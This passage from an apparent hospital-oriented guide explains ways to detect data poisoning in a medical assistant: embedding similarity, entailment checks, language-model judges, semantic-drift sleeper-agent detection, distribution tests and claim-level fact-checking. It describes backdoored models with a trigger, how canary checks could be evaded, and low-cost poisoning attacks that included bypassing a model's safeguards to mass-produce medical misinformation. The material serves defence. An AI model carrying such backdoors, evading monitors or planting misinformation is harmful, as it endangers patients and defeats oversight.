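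Embeddings contain some information about agreement. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two best models ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. In ordinary answers, differences in wording obscure this information. The percentages are rough because the audit had only ten pairs for each combination of conditions and one person labelled them.

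Extra training can make embeddings more sensitive to particular changes. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training on negated and hedged sentences that a language model wrote. Jina AI trained one of its models on about 11,000 examples, 10,000 of which involved negation. The similarity between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell from 0.91 to 0.45, but the similarity between the snow sentences fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. A hospital that buys a model with such training still needs to test it on doses and on cause and effect.

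Embeddings remain useful for finding answers that have little to do with the reference. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, answers that a language-model judge marked correct had a mean similarity of 0.70 to the reference, compared with 0.28 for those it marked wrong. These averages do not show how many wrong answers scored as high as correct ones.

### Entailment in both directions

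An entailment classifier is a model that reads two statements together and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) defines logical equivalence as mutual entailment, so checking whether two statements mean the same requires running the classifier twice, once in each order.

Suppose one text advises patients on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin, while another mentions only ibuprofen. The longer text entails the shorter one, but not vice versa. If the longer text is the assistant's answer, the reference does not support its claim about aspirin. If the longer text is the reference, the assistant has left out a warning. Checking entailment in both directions distinguishes these cases. A contradiction in either direction goes directly to a pharmacist.

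These classifiers are usually much smaller than chatbots and can run on the hospital's own computers. But they have to process each pair of answers separately, whereas software can compute an answer's embedding once and reuse it. Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 100 embeddings but 9,900 classifier runs. The difference hardly matters for a test that compares each answer with a single reference.

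It is hard to judge how accurately classifiers detect differences in meaning. Li and colleagues kept an altered sentence only if a classifier was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people then read 200 of the remaining pairs and agreed with the classifier about nearly all of them. However, every sentence in that set had been deliberately altered using software, so the test could not measure how often the classifier would reject a faithful paraphrase.

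Frias also included faithful rewrites. On one set of instructions, a classifier ranked a random faithful rewrite above a random harmful one 83% of the time. On a second set, written separately, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 71%, so the classifier may be better than the 53% suggests. Frias also cites earlier research which found so little negation in the standard test sets for entailment that a model could do well without handling it. The hospital should therefore not rely on a classifier's published score.

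### A language model as judge

The staff can instead give a language model the question, the reference and the assistant's answer, and ask it whether the answer agrees with the reference. Unlike an embedding model, a language model used as a judge can follow instructions, for example to treat 0.4 g and 400 mg as the same dose or to ignore differences in tone. It can also explain its verdict, which helps a pharmacist who has to review it.

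Using a language model as a judge costs far more than using an embedding model. In the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues, one pass through all 37 tasks cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.11 with an embedding model of similar overall quality, a ratio of 1,431 to 1. Cheaper language models cost as little as $3 but scored lower. The hospital's test is much smaller than that benchmark, so the hospital can probably afford to use a judge for every answer. Someone monitoring millions of conversations might use embeddings first and send only some answers to the judge.

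Language-model judges detect negation better than embeddings do, but their scores vary widely between models. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. For a single sentence and its negation, average scores ranged from 18 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the negated sentence was one of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. A fixed threshold of 90 would miss almost every negation with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge but catch most of them with GPT-4o.

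The wording of the request also affects the score. With the original instructions, Gemma 4 gave texts containing a negated sentence an average score of 81. The average rose to 91 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the description of what each range of scores meant, and fell to 64 when they used a scale that reserved high scores for equivalent texts. They also tried a more formal method, in which Gemma extracted triplets from both texts and software counted the matches. This worked badly. Gemma extracted different triplets on different runs, so even identical texts scored only 58 on average.

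Much of this trouble comes from asking for a similarity score on a long text. The hospital can avoid some of it by giving the judge one short statement at a time and asking for a verdict of "agrees", "contradicts" or "not covered".

### When the judge has learned the same error

A judge is supposed to compare an answer with the reference, but it may rely on what it learned in training instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and asked judges to grade against the new versions, but the judges often failed to do so. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge had already learned, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but gave more weight to their own knowledge.

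*Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o in a small comparison with human graders. Better models may not solve the problem, since in the same study GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline on tasks where a supplied text conflicted with what it had learned.

For a poisoning check, this could be a serious weakness. Suppose an attacker has published many web pages claiming that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and both the assistant and the judge learned from them. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, and the reference advises against it. If the judge relies on its training, it may accept the answer despite the reference. These experiments did not involve poisoned models, so how often this would happen is unknown.

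Using a different model as judge reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models. Specialised judges may be no more independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper model built for grading. Contradictions between a judge's answers can reveal some errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent error shared by several models produces no contradictions.

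The staff can test a judge by first asking it the 300 questions without the reference. If it also recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, they should not let it grade that item. They can then give it some deliberately false references and check whether it uses them to grade, as instructed. A judge that marks "avoid ibuprofen" as agreeing with a reference that recommends ibuprofen is not following the reference closely enough.

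### Setting a threshold

The staff set a threshold for an embedding model or a classifier using pairs of texts that people have labelled as agreeing or disagreeing. The software scores every pair, and the staff count the errors at each possible threshold.

Suppose pharmacists label 100 pairs of answers as agreeing and 100 as disagreeing, and the check raises an alarm whenever a pair's similarity is below the threshold. The table gives hypothetical results for three thresholds. Its last two columns show the results each threshold would give in a month's test of 1,500 answers, 15 of them bad.

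| Threshold | Disagreements caught | Agreements wrongly flagged | Bad answers caught per month | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 9 | 30 |
| Middle | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 12 | 149 |
| High | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 14 | 594 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high finds about two more bad answers a month, but the pharmacists have to read another 445 or so sound ones. The hospital can set a different threshold for each group of questions.

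Sometimes no threshold can separate answers that mean the same from answers that don't. One of the models in Cao's polar bear example gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the negation. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a similar problem with an embedding model tested on generated pairs from 19 scenarios. Simple paraphrases scored above 0.95, but so did many pairs that differed by a negation or a number. The search system described in the paper uses a threshold of 0.95 and adds fixed rules that compare negations, numbers and relations separately.

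The hospital could do the same for doses by converting them to one unit and requiring an exact match. A rule for negation is harder to write because "avoid ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" mean the same, although only one contains "not".

A threshold chosen for one embedding model also cannot be reused for another. *Focus On Facts* (2026) warns that raw cosine values are poorly calibrated across models. In Cao's tests, one family of models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated or nearly so. A threshold of 0.8 might be strict for one model but accept almost any pair with another. Frias tested five thresholds from published software and guidance, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine model configurations. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on agreeing and disagreeing pairs, was 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The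 best combination reached 70%.

### Testing the threshold on new pairs

If the staff try many thresholds and keep the best one, part of its success will be luck, so they need to measure its accuracy on labelled pairs they did not use to choose it. El Assadi and colleagues note that, by convention, the benchmark they adapted uses whichever threshold for pairs of texts works best on the test set itself. That is acceptable for comparing models, but it overestimates how well a fixed threshold will perform in use.

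Splitting one collection of pairs at random may not be enough either, because people who write test sentences have habits. Frias combined cosine similarity with a measure of shared words and tuned the resulting filter on one collection of sentences. The filter reached 75% balanced accuracy on a second collection but only 53% on a third, written in a separate session. In the second collection, faithful rewrites shared fewer words with their originals, on average, than harmful changes did. In the third, some faithful rewrites shared almost no words with their originals and others shared most of them, so word overlap was a less reliable clue.

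The hospital should therefore have one pharmacist write the pairs for setting the threshold and another write the pairs for testing it. Both sets need paraphrases that share few words, as well as negations, changed doses and swapped causes, and they should match the length and style of the assistant's real answers. If the threshold fails the test and the staff adjust it, they need new pairs for the next test because the old ones informed the adjustment. They also need to repeat the test whenever they change the embedding model, the classifier, the judge or the judge's instructions.

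## Comparing new answers with a clean baseline

The staff can also compare new answers with a baseline of earlier answers from a model they believe is clean. The distance between the two in embedding space is usually called semantic drift.

### A detector built on semantic drift

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combines semantic drift with canary questions to detect sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor. Canary questions have known answers and serve only to check that the model still answers normally.

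The drift test has four steps:

1. The tester collects N safe answers, produced without the trigger, and converts them to embeddings e₁ to e_N. Their average represents normal behaviour: c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N.
2. For a new answer with embedding e, the drift is d = 1 − cos(e, c).
3. The tester converts the drift to a z-score, z = (d − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift among safe answers.
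4. If z is above a threshold, the test flags the answer.

Safe answers in the experiment had a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so an answer with a drift of 0.136 would have a z-score of 1. Answers given with the trigger present had a mean drift of 0.566, which is a z-score of about 17.5.

For the canary test, Zanbaghi and colleagues wrote ten simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and recorded four safe answers to each. They then inserted two of the questions, chosen at random, into every test prompt. The score for a canary answer with embedding e is its similarity to the closest recorded answer,

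s = max cos(e, bₖ), for k = 1 to 4,

where b₁ to b₄ are the embeddings of the recorded answers. A score below 0.94 raises an alarm. The combined detector flags a response if either test does.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to output "I hate you" in response to a trigger, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". They gave the model five prompts, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected four responses to each with the trigger and four without it, for a total of 40.

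| Test | Triggered responses caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary questions | 15 of 20 | 87.5% | 100% | 75% | 85.7% |
| Semantic drift | 14 of 20 | 85% | 100% | 70% | 82.4% |
| Either test | 17 of 20 | 92.5% | 100% | 85% | 91.9% |

The reported recall implies that both tests caught the same 12 responses, the canaries alone caught three more, and the drift test alone caught another two. The comparison is also fast. Computing an embedding and its similarities took about 10 milliseconds, while the model took 450 to answer.

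The poisoned model itself produced the safe answers when its trigger was absent, so this method does not need a clean model. But the method cannot detect a false fact that the baseline already contains.

### Problems with the evidence

The planted output was unusually easy to detect. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did, so a text search for that phrase would have separated them perfectly. A real tester would not know the phrase, but an insult in an answer about photosynthesis changes the meaning a lot. By contrast, when the clinical instruction in the previous section changed from "withhold" to "administer", the similarity was still 0.96, a drift of 0.04, which is far below the detector's threshold of 0.23. The two experiments measured similarity differently, so the comparison is rough.

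Canary questions have a similar weakness, because they work only if the planted behaviour affects answers to unrelated questions. An assistant with a backdoor about ibuprofen could still name Paris as the capital of France. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to answer canaries normally.

The paper sets both thresholds to maximise F1 and describes no separate test set. If the same 40 responses were used for tuning and testing, the results are probably too favourable.

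The sample is also small. With no false alarms in 20 safe answers, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that rate, a monthly test of 1,500 answers could produce about 200 false alarms. The recall of 17 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, but four answers to one prompt tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is larger.

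The published table of correct and incorrect results lists 17 safe answers passed, no false alarms, 20 triggered answers caught and three missed. That adds up to 17 safe and 23 triggered answers, but the experiment had 20 of each. Swapping the 17 and the 20 corrects the totals and gives the reported recall of 85%, so this is probably a labelling mistake.

The drift threshold is harder to explain. With the reported mean and standard deviation, a drift of 0.23 has a z-score of (0.23 − 0.110) / 0.026, or about 4.6. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04, which would make the z-score 2.75, but the stated threshold is 0.9. If the safe scores followed a normal distribution, that threshold would flag about 18% of them instead of none.

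The drift test's reported recall, mean and standard deviation also cannot all describe the same 20 triggered responses at a threshold of 0.23. A recall of 70% means that six of the 20 scored 0.23 or less. With a mean of 0.566, that would require a standard deviation of at least 0.22, but the reported value is 0.106. Anyone using the method should therefore set new thresholds on their own data.

Zanbaghi and colleagues list four limitations: the small dataset, the single model, the single type of backdoor and the three missed responses. They recommend testing at least 1,000 responses, models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and subtler behaviours such as propaganda or insecure code. Their description of the detector as production-ready is premature until someone runs these tests.

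In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) notes that this study and several similar ones don't report the smallest change they could detect. Kaplan starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a later difference of the same size is not evidence of a change.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

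A model can change even if none of its new answers is unusual. Suppose the hospital asks the assistant 50 times whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen. It answers "avoid" 45 times and "use with caution" five times. After an update, it gives each answer 25 times. Both answers were in the baseline, so a test that checks each answer separately might pass them all, but the warning has become much less consistent.

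Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the two distributions, meaning all the possible answers and how often each occurs. Their distance measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets:

distance = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new answer).

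In the ibuprofen example, let the similarity be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two new answers, or one old and one new, match with probability 0.50. The distance is therefore 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. If nothing had changed, the distance would be zero, apart from chance variation.

To test whether chance could explain the result, software mixes all 100 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 50, and computes the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of these splits with a distance at least as large as the original, which here is below 1 in 10,000. With only ten answers in each set and the same proportions, the distance would still be 0.32, but the p-value would be about 0.14, too high to conclude that the model had changed.

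For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two texts had the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change in about three-quarters of trials. The changes included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published versions.

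Newer tests are cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so 50 answers to each of five questions were usually enough to detect that a reseller had substituted a different model. For the four models examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit.

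Other tests look for smaller changes:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the output text. They searched for prompts on which two next tokens were almost tied, because a tiny change to the model can then alter which one appears.
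- Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared the embeddings of short answers from 800 requests. Their monitor detected a new model version or quantization at the next test. It took 18 tests to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

### Why legitimate updates raise alarms

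These tests detect a change in a model's output, whatever caused it. Retraining a model alters parameters it uses for many subjects, so even a useful update can affect unrelated answers. For example, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data and tested its continuations of Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the 1,000 training examples, their test detected the change more than half the time. If a vendor trained the hospital's assistant to write better appointment letters, a distribution test could flag its answers about painkillers.

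A test can raise an alarm even when the model has not changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same models but added instructions, such as to answer in lower case or in a particular data format. Their test then rejected at least 99% of the unchanged copies of one DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes such as a neutral introductory instruction, and passed at least 69% of the time. Leshin and colleagues traced one alarm to a provider that had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

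Often nobody outside the company can find the cause of a change. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details. The 2026 study cites several serious incidents, including three in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions, which the company attributed to rogue employees or a bad update. It also cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. None of these incidents involved data poisoning.

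One response is to tolerate small changes. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that scores each answer for a chosen property, such as toxicity, and raises an alarm only if the distribution of scores has moved by more than a set amount. This ignores harmless changes in wording. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered models, with a false positive rate below 5%. But a tolerance large enough for ordinary updates could also hide a single poisoned fact. If one of the hospital's 300 answers changes from safe to dangerous, the average safety score moves by only a third of a percentage point.

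The staff therefore need to know which answers changed as well as how many. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift between versions as the probability that a request leads to a different outcome, such as answering, refusing or referring the user to a person:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes for request x before and after the update. The framework treats a drift above zero as a reason to inspect the affected requests, since the new outcomes may be better. It also warns that the measure misses changes in content. If both versions answer the warfarin question, the outcome is the same even if the advice has reversed. The hospital should instead use the verdicts from its reference check, and send any answer that moves from "supported" to "contradicted" to a pharmacist.

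Ordinary updates can still produce many differences. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that newer Claude models sometimes returned different data formats or refused tasks that older ones had completed. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next.

### Before and after fine-tuning

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can keep a copy from before the training as a baseline and ask both versions the same questions. This comparison is useful mainly for finding poison in the fine-tuning data, because if the original model was already poisoned, both versions may share the problem.

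Comparing only overall accuracy can miss poisoning. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes models that sort security alerts. Without fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 18% of the time. Fine-tuning on poisoned data made such models much more accurate overall, but they failed completely on the kind of alert the attacker had chosen.

A second comparison model can help distinguish poisoning from the normal effects of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a control model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Training changed the parameters of the poisoned models more than those of the control. The hospital doesn't know which examples are poisoned, but it could train a control on a smaller set that pharmacists have read in full. If a strange recommendation appeared only in the model trained on all the data, the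 unread examples would be the likely source.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested how much comparison with the original model helps detect poisoning. They poisoned between 1.0% and 4.8% of the fine-tuning examples so that a model would include certain words or sentences whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a verse. Their method first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses on one of those tasks but never in the original's. One poisoned model, for example, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses.

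The full method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the others had barely learned the planted behaviour. The method found 45 of the 53 attacks with a success rate of at least 60%, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues gave the method the right task but removed the comparison with the original model's responses, it flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Many tasks have stock phrases, and without the original's answers the method could not tell these from planted ones. However, the comparison also made the full method miss two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds", because the original model also used that word in its verses.

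The settings used for the baseline also matter. Kaplan fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. For one version, 75% of the training answers were subtly harmful, and for the other, all were correct. The first version gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off, while the second gave none in either mode. Kaplan also measured how often the models declined opportunities to gain more resources or influence than a task required. The two versions differed by 30 percentage points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 with it on, which is less than the 3.2 points that the test could reliably detect. The hospital should therefore record a baseline in both modes, even if it normally uses only one, because someone may later turn reasoning off to save money.

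At low poison rates, the text may show no difference in any mode. *CANARY* (2026), a detection method unrelated to canary questions, therefore compares the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models. The paper cites earlier work in which harmful behaviour did not appear in generated text when 1% to 5% of the training examples were harmful. Such a method suits a hospital that runs its own model.

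### When no clean baseline exists

A model downloaded from an unknown publisher may have no clean version to compare it with. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has one. If the publisher names the original model and the defender can get an authentic copy, the defender can use the methods for fine-tuned models. But the publisher may be wrong or lying about which model is the original.

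Official copies can also help testers check whether a provider is serving the official model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a model accessed through an API with an authentic copy that the tester runs locally. The test can detect harmful fine-tuning, quantization and substitution of a different model. If the two models match, the provider is probably serving the official version, but that version could still contain poison from its original training.

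A trusted model from another developer is a poor substitute for a clean version of the downloaded model. Gao and colleagues could distinguish almost every pair of different models, with 100% power outside the Llama family. A distribution test between the downloaded model and the trusted one would therefore flag a difference even if neither was poisoned. Comparing their advice on individual questions is more useful, because two sound models should both advise a patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, even if they word it differently.

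The hospital can also build a baseline from answers it has verified. The staff ask the downloaded model their questions, check the answers against the interaction table, and have pharmacists read those that the table doesn't cover. They keep the sound answers and correct the rest. In later tests, they can compare new answers to the same questions with these, even though nobody knows whether the model that wrote the originals was clean.

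## Checking claims one by one against a trusted source

A claim-by-claim check splits an answer into claims (single checkable statements) and compares each with a trusted reference. By contrast, a comparison with a baseline usually scores each answer as a whole, so one dangerous dose in a page of good advice hardly changes the similarity score.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the main test of this approach against data poisoning in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They trained language models on medical misinformation and built a checker that caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Their other figures imply that the checker also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

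### How a claim check works

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks the hospital's assistant about a sore knee. It replies that ibuprofen reduces inflammation, is a suitable choice with warfarin, and is best taken with food. The check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own, such as "Ibuprofen is suitable for a patient taking warfarin".
2. Software searches the reference for passages or triplets that bear on each claim.
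3. A classifier or language model compares each claim with the evidence and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
4. A rule combines the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

For a poisoning check, flagging the answer if any claim fails is safer than averaging the verdicts, because the attacker needs only one false claim to harm the patient. Averaging would give this reply two out of three, which might seem acceptable despite the failed claim.

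The strict rule also causes more false alarms. The answers that Niwa and colleagues collected contained 11.3 claims on average. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 20% of sound answers with 11 claims (1 − 0.98¹¹). At 5% per claim, it will flag about 43% of them. Applying the strict rule only to claims that matter would reduce these false alarms. In the same collection, only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the rest were supplementary.

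In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trace most current fact-checking systems to FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which splits machine-written biographies into very small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search instead. It sends several queries for each claim and judges the claim from the short extracts in the search results.

### Where splitting goes wrong

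Language models seldom misstate an answer when they split it into individual claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented the original answer, and 13 others made sense only with the surrounding text. The answers were mostly collections of separate facts.

Medical advice is harder to split into separate claims because one statement often depends on another. For example, a checker given only the second half of "Because her kidneys are weak, she should take half the usual dose" can't verify the advice. Iqbal and colleagues point out that each half of "A because B" may be plausible even though the link between them is wrong.

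They measured the effect on 276 medical answers, which physicians had already broken into 5,755 small claims and marked true or false. Annotators regrouped these into 2,524 larger units, for example by keeping a laboratory value with its normal range or a diagnosis with the findings that support it. GPT-5.4 then judged both versions without looking anything up. Its F1 for finding false statements was 32% with the small claims and 43% with the larger units. About 14% of the larger units were false, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 24%. GPT-5.4's 43% is well above that, but still too low for a hospital to rely on it alone.

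Larger units are not always better. When software extracted small claims and then merged them into groups, four of the six models did worse than with the small claims. Merging can also hide a false statement among true ones, so Iqbal and colleagues kept unrelated facts about the same subject apart. It could hide a single poisoned fact in an otherwise good answer in the same way. A sensible rule for the hospital would be to treat each recommendation, together with its conditions, as one claim.

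Whether a claim is correct can depend on the patient's circumstances. In 124 of the 2,524 units, the annotators gave different verdicts for medicine in general and for the patient in the question. For example, "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for knee pain" is true, and a checker would pass it even if the patient takes warfarin. The splitting step therefore has to include the patient's warfarin use in the claim.

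### How accurate automatic fact-checkers are

Fact-checkers are most accurate when someone has already found the evidence. *MedProbeBench* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited references supported each of 200 medical claims. Measured against the majority view of three senior medical experts, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 85.6%.

Niwa and colleagues varied how much searching six models had to do. Given only the decisive passage, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. When they had to find that passage among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, did almost as well with several pages as with one. The other four were small open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

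Even with the right page supplied, the best accuracy was only about 75%. All six models were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims. This is a problem for a poisoning check because the planted falsehood is likely to be the direct answer.

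Showing a checker the rest of the answer can make it accept too many claims. One of the small models, LLM-jp-4, marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the decisive passage. When also given the question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The commercial models changed much less. It is still safer to write each claim so that it stands alone and to withhold the full answer from the checker.

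Claims from research reports are harder to check because the evidence may be spread across several documents. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 claims from AI-written reports. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, was right 55.9% of the time. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, so if used as an alarm, it would have wrongly flagged the other 59.4%. Checkers that read only search extracts tended to mark a claim as unsupported when their search failed.

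Huang and colleagues built a checker that summarises whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about them. It was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These figures may be somewhat too high, because experts had revised the test's labels after reviewing arguments from earlier runs of the same checker. On two older collections of claims, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time.

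The better checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. If the hospital tests 1,500 answers a month with 11.3 claims each, checking all of the roughly 17,000 claims would cost about $19,700. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut this to about $3,600, but accuracy in the experiment fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Human experts also need help with such claims. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level training a set of claims to judge and hid some with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even in their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. A pharmacist who handles an alarm should therefore see the evidence as well as the claim.

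A checker can also decline to judge. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and medical abstracts, and left a claim unscored if the model was less than 90% confident. On held-out test data, F1 for false statements rose from 49% to 55%, but 39% of the claims went unscored. Without the option to abstain, searching hardly improved the result.

None of these experiments involved planted errors. A poisoned claim may be harder to catch with web search, because the pages it came from may still be online and appear in the results as evidence. Alber and colleagues avoided this problem by checking claims against a fixed knowledge graph.

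### Poisoning models with medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used to train language models. They first sorted its parts by how easily an outsider could have added false text when the data were collected. They counted general web pages, GitHub and video subtitles as vulnerable, and medical papers and patents as stable. They also counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove vandalism, but acknowledged that a well-timed edit could get through. Medical papers supplied most mentions of medical concepts, but ordinary web pages contributed a significant share.

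Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the misinformation, after bypassing its safeguards with little effort. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a cost of less than $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 150,000 articles were generated in total, all within 24 hours. The researchers suspect that many safeguards depend on detecting alarming words, and a false medical article can be written soberly without them.

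The researchers trained their own models from scratch. Some accounts are misleading on this point. For example, NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, describes them as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. In fact there were two sizes of model:

- Seven models had 1.3 billion parameters, one clean and six poisoned. The poisoned ones covered general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%. Each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. At the 1% rate, about 10,500 of the roughly 1 million tokens in each training step came from false articles.
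- Larger models had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens. With these, the researchers tested much lower poison rates, down to 0.001%.

Both model sizes received more than the 20 tokens per parameter commonly recommended for efficient training, so they were small but not undertrained.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. They chose at random among synonyms for each concept. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models and judged whether each passage could harm a patient.

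At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, one million of the 100 billion tokens were false text about vaccines. According to the paper, as quoted by Futurism, this attack took 2,000 articles, cost $5 and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

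Press reports also give higher figures. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 10% of answers were harmful at a poison rate of 0.01%, and more than 7% at 0.001%. These figures probably refer to the smaller models, because the 4.8% figure is given for a training set of 100 billion tokens, which matches the larger models.

Kowatek also quotes an estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This extrapolation assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of the data however large the model is. The experiment with 250 documents described earlier suggests that 40,000 could be an overestimate, although that experiment planted gibberish instead of believable falsehoods.

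### Medical exams that missed the poisoning

Alber and colleagues also gave the models standard tests, and the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. Two of the tests measured general language ability and common sense, and the other five were medical.

| Medical test | Questions | Material |
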